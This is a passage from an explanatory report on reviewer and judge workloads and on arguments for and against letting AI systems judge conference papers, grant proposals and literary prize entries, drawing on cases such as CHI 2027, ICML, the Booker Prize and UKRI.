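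The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every good entry they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. Including known good entries in an audit is therefore useful too, because it shows how many the readers miss.

### CHI 2027's attempt to keep people responsible

The human-computer interaction conference CHI planned four automated tools for 2027. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) promise that no AI system will decide whether to accept or reject a paper, and accept that a "human in the loop" is not enough. They also promise to explain what each tool does and doesn't do, where human judgement comes in, how they tested it and what its limitations are.

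CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* sets out what the AI tools were to do and who would decide. Associate chairs manage individual papers, subcommunity chairs oversee groups of associate chairs, and six papers chairs run the whole process.

| Tool | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Looks for missing reviewer details and topic descriptors | Authors get a report and a short time to fix problems |
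| Matching | Matches papers to associate chairs and suggests three reviewers per paper | The associate chair can accept the reviewers or choose others |
| Desk-reject support | Flags papers that may be incomplete, not anonymous or out of scope | Associate and subcommunity chairs check each flag |
| Rubric report (not used in 2027) | Assesses originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | The associate chair decides; a subcommunity chair and a papers chair confirm any rejection |

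People can easily correct the first two tools and can verify many of the third's flags, such as an author's name left in the text, within minutes. Cox and colleagues say that in testing, the third tool found problems people had missed, and they argue that people and machines fail in different ways. An older experiment cited by Kim and colleagues offers some support for this. Only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws.

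The rubric report was much riskier because it assessed merit. It was meant to stop papers with no realistic chance of acceptance before full review. CHI 2026 (2025) had introduced a similar stage, in which people applied criteria such as "grossly insufficient" data or a contribution too small for the paper's length. For 2027, associate chairs were to read each paper that the AI had marked as a candidate for rejection, together with the AI's assessment, so they would have known the AI's verdict before forming their own.

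On 27 August, Crichton (2026) described the plan on Mastodon as chairs reading AI summaries in order to reject 40% to 50% of submissions. The conference's own description, however, requires the associate chair to read the paper. The same day, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Two days later, the chairs' account of the tools listed the rubric report as not used in CHI 2027.

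The plan had three people approving each rejection, but in practice the associate chair would have been the only real check. If CHI had received as many papers as the year before (6,730) and rejected 40% to 50% at this stage, each of the six papers chairs would have had about 450 to 560 rejections to confirm. At five minutes per paper, that is around 40 hours of work, and five minutes isn't enough to reassess a research paper.

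CHI now assigns one associate chair instead of two to each paper that reaches full review. Grootjen and Matviienko (2026), in *Insights Into the Program Committee*, report that this is the main reason the number of associate chairs fell from 1,109 to 642. Three outside reviewers assess the paper, and the associate chair recommends the outcome. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but leaves no second associate chair to notice if the first relies too heavily on a tool. Cox and colleagues plan to report on the tools after the conference.

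## How many entries a human panel can read

An organiser that wants people to read every entry, or to check an AI system's rejections properly, has to find the hours for it. A simple formula gives the number:

hours per reader = entries × readings per entry × hours per reading ÷ number of readers

Three competitions from 2026 show how much the load can vary. The number of Commonwealth readers and all the reading times are assumptions.

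| | Commonwealth stories | Booker novels | ICML papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 7,806 | 163 | 23,918 |
| Readings per entry | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Time per reading | 15 minutes | 6.3 hours | 4 hours |
| Readers | 40 | 5 | 17,310 |
| Hours per reader | 48 | 1,030 | 21 |

### Stories, novels and papers

A reasonable guess at the length of an average story is 3,500 words, the middle of the Commonwealth prize's permitted range. At 238 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, one story takes just under 15 minutes and all the entries take about 1,900 hours. Forty first readers would have about 195 stories each, or six hours of reading a week for two months. Taking five minutes of notes per story would raise each reader's total from 48 hours to 64. With 100 readers giving about 50 hours each, two people could read every story in full and take notes. A judge needs about 49 hours to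 read the whole longlist of 200 stories.

Novels are a much heavier load, especially at the Booker Prize, where every judge considers every book, so adding a judge doesn't reduce the others' reading. Mary Beard, chair of the 2026 panel, says in the Booker Prize Foundation's *Longlist for Booker Prize 2026 ‘rewards risk’* (2026) that the five judges each read 163 books in seven months. If the books average 90,000 words, or about 300 pages, reading them takes about 1,030 hours, as much as a full-time job over the same period. The total may be lower, since six of the 13 longlisted books have fewer than 250 pages, but the estimate leaves out rereading.

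ICML's reviewers had far less to read. Four reviews for each of its 24,661 papers would have been about 5.5 per reviewer, and in the main track Kim and colleagues counted 5.2 each (90,822 reviews by 17,310 people). That is 21 hours of work at four hours per review, or 42 at eight.

Most reviewers also review for other conferences and journals. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers, most of them senior academics, and estimated that they write 25 to 32 reviews a year on average. At four hours each, that is about three working weeks. A single conference can also assign more reviews than ICML did. An interviewee in *Beyond Detection* (2026) put the load at 8 to 15 reviews.

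The load on area chairs and senior area chairs is more worrying. ICML had about 14 papers for each area chair and 98 for each senior area chair. Its reviews averaged around 3,500 characters, or perhaps 600 words, so a senior area chair would need about 16 hours just to read every review of 98 papers once. *Position* (2026) argues that few senior area chairs at machine learning conferences would have time to go through so many papers and their reviews. In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), area chairs said they sometimes had over 20 papers for one conference and found it hard to keep track of them all.

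### How juries get through the books

Book prizes rarely expect every judge to finish every book. *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think* (Makkai, 2026) draws on experience of six juries in eight years, including the Pulitzer Prize and National Book Award juries. The biggest prizes get up to 600 valid submissions, and judges have about six months. For the first round, they usually divide the books alphabetically, by interest or at random, and one judge may be responsible for 200. Each judge then passes the promising books on to the others.

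Judges also stop reading once they realise that they don't love a book. Makkai knows of one who claims to have read at least 20 pages of each of the 500 submissions for a major prize, but that judge took a sabbatical to do it. At 300 words a page, those first pages alone would take 210 hours. But a judge who reads 20 pages of each of 200 novels and then finishes the best 50 needs about 380 hours, compared with 1,260 for reading all 200 in full.

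Splitting the first round makes the result depend on which judge reads a book first. Makkai describes a book that four of the five judges would have loved, but whose first reader is the fifth. If the organiser assigns first readers at random, such a book has a one in five chance of being eliminated. If two judges start each book and either can advance it, the book will always reach the next round. A judge with 200 books would then have to start another 200, which would take about 84 more hours.

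All five Booker judges look at every book, but Kiley Reid, a judge in 2025, told The Stacks' *Unabridged* (2025) that they may skim, and that she set the most impressive books aside to read properly later. The 153 books came in monthly batches of 25 to 30. Before each meeting, the judges marked every book in the batch red, amber or green, but they could still discuss one that most of them had marked red. The final meeting to choose the longlist lasted five and a half hours.

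The judges then reread the longlist and read the shortlist a third time. Reid found some books weaker on a second reading and others funnier or more subtle than she had thought. A judge who gives up after 20 pages is most likely to miss the books that improve on rereading.

The load is heavy even when judges skim. Reid usually likes to read three books a month, and at that pace 153 books would take more than four years. She stopped her own writing to keep up. Beard fell behind and checked into a hotel to read all day, according to an interview with the Booker Prize Foundation. Patricia Lockwood, another 2026 judge, told the foundation that her approach was "triaging" and that reading long novels on a tablet had given her severe tendonitis. In Prospect's *eyes on the prize*, a 2020 judge recalls reading 162 books, one a day, with a job and a newborn. At 238 words a minute, that would take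 about six hours a day, so this judge probably read much faster or skimmed.

### Whether heavy loads make judging worse

Many people assume that judgement gets worse after a long run of decisions, which psychologists call decision fatigue. The best-known evidence is a study of parole hearings, in which judges were much more likely to release prisoners they saw in the morning or after a food break. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that critics have argued the study overestimated the effect, and that an unpublished replication found a weaker one.

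Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test with nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate the urgency of each call. Before the analysis, they predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their most common rating and rate calls as more urgent. They compared nurses late in the morning shift with fresh colleagues answering calls at the same time, and calls before breaks with calls after them. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis that fatigue had no effect as under the hypothesis that it had the predicted effect.

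Other evidence suggests the opposite. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, one of which examined 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Forecasts were less accurate when an analyst issued many in one day. But analysts may issue many forecasts on unusually hectic days, when forecasting is harder anyway.

Handling calls and making forecasts are not much like reading novels for seven months. Still, the Swedish result is a good reason to doubt that a judge reads the 30th story of the day less well simply because they have already made 29 decisions. It provides little evidence about judges who fall behind schedule and start to skim, which is probably the greater danger.

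The order of entries could matter even to a rested judge. Reid says that some of the best books came in the first batch and set a very high bar for her, and that she gave more reds than anyone else on the panel. This is only one judge's impression. When all the judges receive the same batch at the same time, an outstanding book can make the rest of the batch look worse to all of them. If each judge reads in a different random order, these effects partly cancel out. The Booker can't easily do this for its whole list because it receives books over several months, but a prize that closes entries before reading starts can.

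Academic reviewers believe that overload harms their work. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 110 of the 120 respondents named heavy workload as an obstacle to better reviews, and 82 said that other people's reviews were often shallow or very short. But 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high quality, so reviewers may be poor judges of the problem.

Studies of the reviews themselves disagree. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) measured how well reviewers' marks at ICLR predicted a paper's later citations. For papers based on mathematical proofs, the rank correlation fell from 0.55 in 2019–2023 to 0.38 in 2024–2025, and it fell similarly for papers based on benchmarks. Part of the fall may be because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so their ranking is less settled. Reviewers' average confidence also fell, from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, but most of that drop had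 happened by 2023.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, found that neither the typical review nor the worst tenth got steadily worse. They sampled about 1,000 reviews per round from three conference systems, including ICLR and NeurIPS, and measured how much each review contained, how usable its suggestions were and how closely its criticisms referred to the paper. They suggest that people may notice more bad reviews because there are more reviews. However, these measures don't test whether a criticism is correct, and a chatbot can easily make a careless review longer and more specific.

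Both studies describe conferences that were growing, but growth doesn't necessarily give each reviewer more papers. ICLR kept about four reviews per paper, partly by requiring authors to review. The closest evidence on reviewer load comes from classrooms where students grade each other. According to *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025), many studies suggest that students rush or lose interest when they have more than five pieces to review, while grades become much less valid with fewer than two or three reviewers per piece. Experienced readers can surely manage more than five short texts, so the students' limit doesn't apply to them. But asking each person to read more so that each entry gets more opinions can make the reading careless enough to cancel the benefit.

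Overloaded reviewers can also turn to AI without the organiser's agreement. Some ICML reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had relied on a language model more than they intended because they felt overwhelmed.

### Accepting fewer entries

The most direct way to cut the load is to limit entries. The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026) allows each imprint, or publishing label, to submit up to three works, so that all five judges can consider every submission. Setting the limit by imprint helps large publishers that have many of them. Self-published authors can't enter. An imprint that publishes only one contemporary work a year can't make a normal submission, but it can ask the judges to "call in" its book.

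Limits can also reward past success, which may disadvantage new publishers. In 2013, a Booker judge wrote in The Independent that the prize had changed its rules to favour publishers who had done well before, in an attempt to control the number of submissions. The judge had given up a social life and a lot of work to read the books, and welcomed anything that reduced the number.

Funders set similar limits for universities. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, introduced them in 2015 to raise success rates and bases them on each organisation's past applications and awards, according to NERC's *Discovery science*. A university with a poor record can therefore submit fewer applications, which gives it fewer chances to improve that record.

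Somebody still has to choose which applications go forward. The University of St Andrews' *Demand managed funding calls* says each school will run its own peer review for one scheme that expects only a few applications per institution. If 20 universities each read ten drafts and submit two, the funder receives 40 proposals instead of 200, but university staff have already read 200 drafts. Salmon reports a concern from a review of UKRI's methods that institutions may be less experienced at selection and make worse choices. Researchers whose university rejects their draft may never get an outside expert's opinion.

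It is fairer to announce a limit before people start writing. The University of Birmingham (2025) asks funders to set a fixed limit at the outset and not to cut numbers after receiving outlines. UKRI aims to set limits when a call opens, but may impose them later in exceptional circumstances (*Demand management for funding applications*).

Entry fees discourage casual entries and can pay for readers. The People's Book Prize's *Rules of Entry* sets a fee of £100 for a publisher's first submission, £75 for the second and £50 for each one after that. If a publisher can't pay, the prize considers its case individually. Charging less for each extra book rewards publishers who enter many, so a prize that wants fewer entries should charge more for each extra one. Even a small fee could deter someone who is submitting dozens of machine-written stories, but it also keeps out writers with little money,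 especially in poorer countries. A waiver helps only those who know about it and are willing to ask.

### Reading less of each entry

Organisers can also ask for a short first submission and read the full version only if it looks promising. The Booker Prize Foundation (2026) does this for books that publishers ask its new children's prize to call in. The judges start with a letter from the book's editor. If it appeals to them, they read the first chapter, and if they like that, one judge reads the rest and decides whether to recommend the book to the panel. This takes little time, but the Foundation says that the persuasiveness of the letter makes a difference, so a good book with a dull letter may be rejected before the judges read any of it.

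Asking for short outlines first also reduces the reading for grants. Suppose 1,000 proposals each need three readers, and a reading takes two hours for a full proposal and 20 minutes for an outline. Reading everything in full takes 6,000 hours. Reading outlines first and inviting 300 full proposals takes 2,800 hours, and the other 700 applicants don't have to write a full proposal. However, applicants wait longer for a decision, and the panel is more likely to reject projects whose strength is in the detail, such as a careful method for an ordinary-sounding question.

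A partial lottery saves no reading if the panel reads every proposal and draws lots only among those it can't separate. It only avoids some of the discussion at the end. A lottery held before anyone reads treats all entries equally and can halve the load, but it also removes half of the best entries. Even an AI screen as weak as the best model in the UKRI experiment would lose only about 31% of the best entries when removing half of all entries.

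### Finding more readers

Applicants can review each other's proposals, which funders call distributed peer review. If every applicant reviews five proposals, every proposal gets five reviews, however many people apply. ICML similarly requires some authors to review, which helps explain why its reviewers averaged only about five papers each even as submissions grew.

Applicants who review each other's proposals can improve their own chances by marking rivals down. A funder can reduce the temptation by dividing applicants into groups with separate budgets and having each group review another group's proposals. Applicants also have less experience on average than chosen experts, and the extra work is hardest on people with heavy teaching or caring duties. The method suits literary prizes less well, because writers may not want competitors to see their unpublished stories.

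Paying more readers avoids most of these problems, and it is cheap for short texts. At £15 an hour, reading every Commonwealth story once in full would cost about £29,000, or less than £4 per story. Novels cost far more. Having one person read each of 600 novels in full would take nearly 3,800 hours and cost about £57,000 at the same rate, not including the jury's time to compare them.

Judges usually work for much less. Makkai puts their fees at between nothing and $5,000. A judge who spends 1,000 hours on a prize for $5,000 earns $5 an hour, so panels will tend to be made up of people who can afford to do it. Conferences mostly pay nothing, and 51 of Bogner and Verdecchia's respondents said that weak incentives or too little recognition held back the quality of their reviews. *Position* proposes rewarding reviewing with a system of credits.

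### UKRI's eight measures

In September 2026, UKRI announced that it would combine several of these methods from October. Times Higher Education reported that UKRI aims to halve decision times by 2031, with a 90-day target for projects that researchers propose themselves.

| Measure | Likely effect on expert reviewers |
|---|---|
| More limits on applications to popular calls | Fewer proposals, with more selection inside universities |
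| Larger and longer grants for government priorities | Fewer competitions, with more at stake in each |
| Freedom for programme directors to choose the method | Depends on what they choose |
| Interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards | More work per proposal |
| More distributed peer review | Applicants take over much of the reviewing |
| A trial of triage by UKRI staff | Fewer weak proposals reach experts |
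| A trial of weighted scoring across several criteria | Probably little |
| A trial of AI assessment on past applications | None yet |

UKRI calls its earlier trials of distributed review promising and is starting more cautiously with AI. According to its *Improving the funding service*, no single measure will suit every call; some measures are already in use, and others still need trials.

Larger grants may be the most contentious of the measures that don't involve AI. Chris McDonald, the science minister, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", and fewer of them would mean less reading. But Salmon quotes Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, as saying that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences. A scholar who needs a few months in an archive gains nothing from a large grant aimed at teams.

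Staff triage will need an audit sample just as an AI screen does, because staff who reject proposals outside their own field can also miss unusual ones.

### Setting a safe number of entries

No study gives a number of entries that every reader can safely handle, so organisers have to work out their own.

1. Have about ten readers go through 20 old entries in full and write whatever notes the real round requires. Use a time that at least three-quarters of them can meet, because a plan based on the average will leave about half of the readers short of time.
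2. Ask each reader how many hours they can give before the deadline, and assign only three-quarters of them. The rest is for illness, rereading and discussion.
3. Decide how many people must read an entry before it can be rejected. Two is a sensible minimum when taste matters, as Makkai's example shows.
4. Divide the assigned hours by the time per entry to get the limit for each reader. Multiply the limit by the number of readers and divide by the readings per entry to get the number of entries the panel can take.

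Suppose a story prize has 40 readers who can each give 60 hours, and a careful reading with notes takes 20 minutes. Of each reader's 60 hours, 45 can be assigned, enough for 135 stories. Together the readers can manage 5,400 readings, or 2,700 stories read twice each. Two readings each of 7,806 stories would take 116 readers. A prize with only 40 should recruit more, limit entries or shorten the first stage before it opens for entries, because after the deadline it can only read less carefully.

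The organiser can test during the round whether the limit is low enough by giving all 40 readers the same ten stories, near the start of the pile for half the readers and near the end for the other half. This takes about 7% of the reading time and would detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points in how often the two groups pass those stories on. If the readers who read them late pass on noticeably fewer, or spend much less time on them, the organiser should give each reader fewer entries the next year.

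## Arguments for and against keeping the final judgement with people

An organiser with enough readers still has to decide which judgements are worth their time. The most obvious reason to use people is that they judge better than AI, but the evidence for that is already mixed and will probably weaken as models improve. Other reasons have little to do with accuracy. Someone has to answer for the decision, for instance, and a prize may mean less if no person chose the winner.

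These reasons call for different amounts of human work, but "human in the loop" can mean that a person signs the decision, reads the finalists, or reads every entry. At the Commonwealth prize, someone could sign a list of 7,600 rejections in a minute. Reading the 25 shortlisted stories takes each judge about six hours, and reading every story once takes about 1,900 hours. An organiser that promises "human oversight" without defining it may have someone sign the decision while entrants expect someone to read every entry.

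### Who answers for the decision

If software in effect decides what happens to a paper, it may be unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the software company is responsible. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, warns that everyone can disclaim a judgement that nobody quite owns. A signature alone doesn't solve this. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), accountability in peer review depends on whether the reviewer understands the judgements in the report and can defend them.

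Many researchers who use AI also think people should keep the final judgement. Of the 14 participants interviewed for *Beyond Detection*, 13 distinguished supporting tasks, such as checking references or polishing language, from judgements that a reviewer must take responsibility for. James Zou, who works on AI reviewing and helped run a conference of AI-written papers, told Stanford (2026) that people should still make the final decisions, with "a clear chain of responsibility".

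The best reply is that an organisation can answer for decisions that none of its staff made individually. Funders already do this when they rely on anonymous outside reviewers, whom applicants can't question. Critics held CRANE and UKRI responsible for the rejections by CRANE's AI tool. A funder that tests its model, publishes the miss rate and corrects its mistakes may be more accountable than one that forwards three unsigned reviews.

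But that makes the funder accountable for its process, not for each result. If it knows only that its model is usually right, it can't tell an applicant why a particular proposal failed. Granta was in a similar position when critics attacked a Commonwealth winner that it had published but not chosen. An organiser that lets a supplier's model pick the winner would also take the blame for a choice it couldn't explain.

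### Whether entrants deserve a reader

A grant proposal can take weeks to write and a novel can take years, so people who submit one may feel entitled to a human reader. Chad Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, makes a related point about PREreview, a site where people publicly review research papers before journals publish them. Authors who want an AI review "can prompt one for themselves", Sansing writes, but they can't get the attention of someone who knows the field that way.

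In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) argues that it is unacceptable for authors to wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds. A human reading may also be worth very little to the entrant if a tired volunteer stops reading after a page. Most grant applicants would probably give up a human reader for a better chance of a correct decision.

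Entrants may not have put in much work. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* is a pledge to decline papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated. Its supporters say that reviewing rests on an assumption that authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them. By the same reasoning, someone who submits forty stories from a chatbot has no claim to forty careful readings. But organisers can't reliably tell who did the work, and the pledge itself describes signs of AI writing as imperfect evidence.

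The claim to a human reader is strongest when the organiser asked for a lot of work or promised that people would assess it. CRANE did both. It could have asked for one-page outlines, announced that software would screen them, and kept its reviewers for a smaller number of full proposals. Organisers decide how much work to ask for, so they can ask for less when they have little time to read it.

### Recognition by people

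Bhardwaj's central claim is that only a peer can say that a piece of work "belongs in our shared conversation". A peer knows the field's current disputes, cares how they turn out and can be embarrassed to be wrong. A literary prize is a similar kind of recognition. The Booker winner learns that five experienced readers preferred the book to 162 others. Just as an election forecast is not an election, a model's prediction of the jury's choice would not be an award, even if it were always right.

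One reply is that the meaning of a verdict depends on custom, and customs change. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that peer review is a recent invention compared with modern science, which dates from the sixteenth century. Readers might come to respect a prize judged by AI if its winners were consistently good, just as chess players care a great deal about ratings calculated by a formula.

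Einstein's famous papers of 1905 were reviewed only by the journal's editors, as Mind Matters (2025) notes, but those editors knew physics. Peer review replaced one kind of human judgement with another. A verdict by AI would be a bigger change, and the organiser would have to be open about it. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, describes a new French prize that is open about a similar change in how entries are written. The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA rewards fiction written by a language model and requires entrants to submit their prompts. A prize with an AI judge could likewise build its own reputation, but it would mislead people if it relied on the reputation of a human jury.

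This argument is much stronger for the final choice than for the early rounds, since few writers regard getting through a first reading as an honour. It also matters less for grants, because their main purpose is to pay for research, although they do help a researcher's reputation.

### Whether reasons are open to challenge

Bhardwaj writes that human reviewers "can be questioned and persuaded", but it is unclear what it would mean to persuade a bot. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) also describes judgement as a social process that people must be able to contest. If an author shows that a reviewer has misread a table, the reviewer can admit the mistake, change the mark and perhaps read the next paper more carefully.

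Many human verdicts are almost impossible to challenge. Literary prizes rarely give rejected writers reasons, and "la Caixa" applicants could not appeal even though two people had confirmed each removal. An AI system could give every entrant detailed reasons and consider a reply within minutes. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes that journals make their use of AI transparent and give authors a right to respond, while human reviewers remain responsible for final judgements.

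The right to respond needs a limit, because an entrant who can argue with a model indefinitely can keep trying arguments until the mark goes up, whether or not the entry deserves it. An organiser could allow one written reply and have a person read it.

A small test suggests why the appeal shouldn't simply go to another run of the model. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a system in which people and AI check each other's critiques, and the area chair sees where they disagree. For one paper submitted to ICLR 2025, which the area chair later rejected, four people checked an AI critique and gave the paper marks of 5, 5, 5 and 6. When the AI checked its own critique, it found nothing wrong and gave the paper 8.

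The four people who checked the AI critique found this easier than writing a full review. Their scores were also much closer together than those of the conference's original reviewers, who had given the same paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Starting from the same critique may have made the four think alike, although one paper isn't enough to establish that.

### Varied taste and unusual work

Unlike most defenders of human judgement, Bryan Wilder thinks AI already assesses the soundness of papers better than the average conference reviewer. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder worries instead about leaving matters of taste to AI. If a few similar models decide which papers matter, researchers will all shape their work to suit them, however capable the models become. Wilder also sees some value in the randomness of current reviewing, because it gives very different ideas a real chance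 of acceptance and gives researchers less reason to write for the reviewers.

AI could influence what people submit even if it made no decisions. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that a tool that only shows reviewers which checks a paper has passed will still encourage more papers that pass those checks. Authors may then spend less effort on work the checks don't reward, such as better theory or exploratory research.

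The strongest reply is Wilder's own proposal. AI would certify that papers are sound, and researchers would train many separate models to recommend papers that match their individual tastes. Readers could then follow the recommendations they found most useful. This might protect unusual work better than randomness does, because randomness also rejects good papers and accepts bad ones. This approach suits papers better than prizes or grants, where somebody has to choose a few winners. But a funder could borrow the idea by letting each panel member pick one grant proposal without the others' agreement.

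Keeping people involved doesn't guarantee a variety of opinions. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* asks whether a paper would need any other reviewers if a machine did the verification and a single human expert judged its significance. A person would still make the judgement, but an unusual paper's acceptance would depend entirely on that person's taste. Three experts who disagree, or three very different models, might give it a better chance.

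### What reviewers learn

Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing in science. Sansing wants to preserve the skills and "mutual learning" that reviewing involves. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, quoted by Mind Matters, warns against skipping the writing because "Writing is thinking". Someone who has to explain why another person's experiment doesn't support its conclusion will probably design their own more carefully.

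If AI took over reviewing, fewer people would learn to judge a paper. The effect might not show for years, because the present area chairs would still know how. Eventually an organiser might struggle to find anyone able to check the AI's verdicts, or to argue that the field's standards should change.

A critic can reply that applicants shouldn't be worse off so that reviewers can be trained. Junior researchers could practise on old papers and compare their reviews with those of experts and AI systems. But they may not try hard if they know their reviews won't affect any decisions. A conference could instead count a trainee's review as one of several, so that it influences the outcome without deciding it alone. Either way, trainees would need to review only some of the entries.

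### The case for delegation

In *Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026), Turner replies that the median reviewer is tired and has taken on too much, unlike the reviewer Bhardwaj describes, who wrestles with a paper and is willing to be persuaded. Turner had spent a weekend reviewing 18 grant proposals and suspected that the marks had depended partly on where each proposal came in the pile. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whom Turner quotes, had just as little confidence in his own judgements after assessing 200 job applications.

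Paul Bloom has asked whether academics are irresponsible if they refuse to use AI that would improve their work. He was writing about authors, but Turner applies the question to reviewers. If a model can compare proposals more fairly, applicants bear the consequences when a reviewer refuses on principle to use it.

King and Worthington list many documented problems with human review, including low agreement between reviewers, bias, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings. It is also slow. Turner and two colleagues wrote a paper on using AI in peer review that has been in review for over six months, although they revised it in less than a week. Turner also cites a study of 16,087 *eLife* manuscripts in which human reviewers covered 68.1% of a paper's claims on average and AI covered 92.8%. Human reviewers may have skipped some of those claims because they rightly judged them unimportant.

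Turner also mentions the study of hungry parole judges, which other researchers dispute. The NeurIPS experiments are much better evidence that panels are inconsistent.

Suppose a funder can award 100 grants, and its panel would choose 50 of the 100 best proposals. If a well-tested model would choose 60, keeping the decision with the panel means funding ten fewer of the best proposals in every round. Researchers lose out, and so might patients waiting for a treatment. Anyone who defends the panel for the sake of recognition or training has to argue that these benefits outweigh that loss.

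Turner wants to hand only part of the process to AI. People would still assess novelty and feasibility, and reviewers would record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, because they might otherwise feel free to stop reading.

### King and Worthington's options for journals

King and Worthington use their results to suggest new policies for journals. In one, a journal would publish an official prompt for AI reviews. Authors would have to submit the resulting review with their paper and a letter about any remaining questions or disagreements. Turner explains that authors could use the prompt to revise their papers before submitting. The editor would also get a second AI review from a private prompt, bring in human reviewers for hard cases and make the final decision.

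Authors would get criticism while they could still act on it, and the letter would give them a right of reply. King and Worthington think such changes could speed up publication and make reviewing less adversarial.

They also acknowledge "concerning downsides". Dolan reports the worry that widespread reliance on AI could make scientific thinking more uniform. King and Worthington list concerns from earlier research, including invented claims, failure to reward novelty, manipulation, breaches of confidentiality and unclear responsibility for errors. Their experiment eased the worry about invented claims but did not test whether AI reviewing would make research more uniform.

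Publishing the prompt would probably make the uniformity worse, because every author would revise for the same reviewer. Keeping the prompt private would only partly help, because Gal's rephrased abstracts gained marks even when the writer didn't know which model would judge them. The plan also depends on recognising hard cases. If both AI reviews miss what is original about a paper, the paper will look like an easy rejection. A journal could guard against this by sending a random sample of apparently easy papers to human reviewers.

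An editor who reads the paper and both reviews is exercising judgement, but one who reads only the reviews may be doing little more than signing off on them. When there are no human reviewers, the decision depends on one editor's taste.

### If AI became the better judge

Baumann and colleagues argue that "today's AI systems" should not produce paper reviews. Their objection is based on how current systems perform, so it might not apply to better ones. Erz thinks language models are already excellent reviewers but agrees with those who want peer review to remain a human undertaking, so greater accuracy would not settle whether people should do it.

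Suppose repeated trials showed that an AI system chose better than any human panel. The arguments for human judgement would fare very differently.

| Argument | If AI judged better | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| People are more accurate | Fails | Nothing |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Still holds | Understand and sign decisions they may have to defend |
| Entrants deserve a reader | Weaker, except where the organiser promised one | Read every entry that the promise covers |
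| A verdict is recognition by people | Still holds | Read the finalists and choose |
| Reasons must be open to challenge | Weaker, because fewer verdicts would be wrong | Hear appeals |
| Varied taste protects unusual work | Still holds if the models are alike | Supply the variety that the models lack |
| Reviewing trains researchers | Still holds | Review some entries |

Of the arguments for human judgement, only the argument that entrants are owed a human reader would require a person to read every entry. An organiser could limit that obligation by announcing how it will judge entries and requiring less work from entrants. For now, accuracy is a second reason for people to read every entry, because an AI screen may reject good ones and most organisers have not measured how often theirs does.

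The remaining arguments for keeping the final judgement with people must also be weighed against the harm done by worse decisions. That harm grows the more AI judges outperform human ones, so it can outweigh even a sound argument.

### Three test cases

If a scheme is open only to people who finished their doctorate within the past ten years, and an applicant finished 14 years ago, software can find the date and a person can confirm it in seconds. That person can then sign the rejection without reviewing the research plan, because the decision doesn't depend on taste and a review would teach them little. The applicant still needs a way to object, because the date may be wrong or the scheme may make allowances for parental leave. If the application is also full of typos, they should play no part in the decision. Rejecting an eligible applicant for poor spelling would be a judgement of merit,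 and it would fall hardest on people writing in a second language.

A borderline grant is much harder. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants who fell just above or just below the funding line, with score differences so small that they could easily be noise. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the difference in later funding.

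If the two proposals are about equally good, replacing the reviewers with a slightly more accurate model wouldn't help much, and the funder has to decide which question it would rather have answered. Trattner and LaRosa argue that experts can establish whether a method is credible, but their assessment can't show that the current distribution of research attention is worth preserving. A public funder should be able to defend its choice, so a person should read both proposals and decide between them according to published priorities. If the priorities don't separate them, drawing lots is more honest than choosing by the second decimal place of their marks.

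The case for a human decision would be weaker if a model could reliably predict which project would produce a useful treatment. Because patients have more at stake than the panel, the funder would need a very good reason to overrule the prediction. People would still have to decide how to weigh a small but likely benefit for many patients against a large but unlikely one for a few.

Recognition matters more than accuracy in choosing the winner of a novel prize. Choosing the second-best novel may be unfair to the best one, but nobody can prove the mistake, and readers can still buy both books. The judges therefore have good reason to read the finalists in full and choose the winner themselves, even if a model could predict their choice.

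It is less clear that judges must also read the books an AI system has ruled out. A jury can honour only a book it has considered. If the system cut 163 novels to 13, the judges could honestly say they had chosen the best of those 13, but not that they had found the best novel of the year, which is what most readers take a prize like the Booker to mean.

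## Rules on AI in judging, and whether they are obeyed

Most research funders and conferences try to keep judgement with people by limiting how their reviewers may use AI. These limits vary widely. Many reviewers broke them at ICML, where researchers have studied them most closely. Few organisers have set equally clear limits on their own automation.

### What funders forbid

The guidelines in the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) rest on two principles, non-delegation and confidentiality. Reviewers may not leave the understanding or evaluation of a proposal to an AI system, or send any part of the proposal to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

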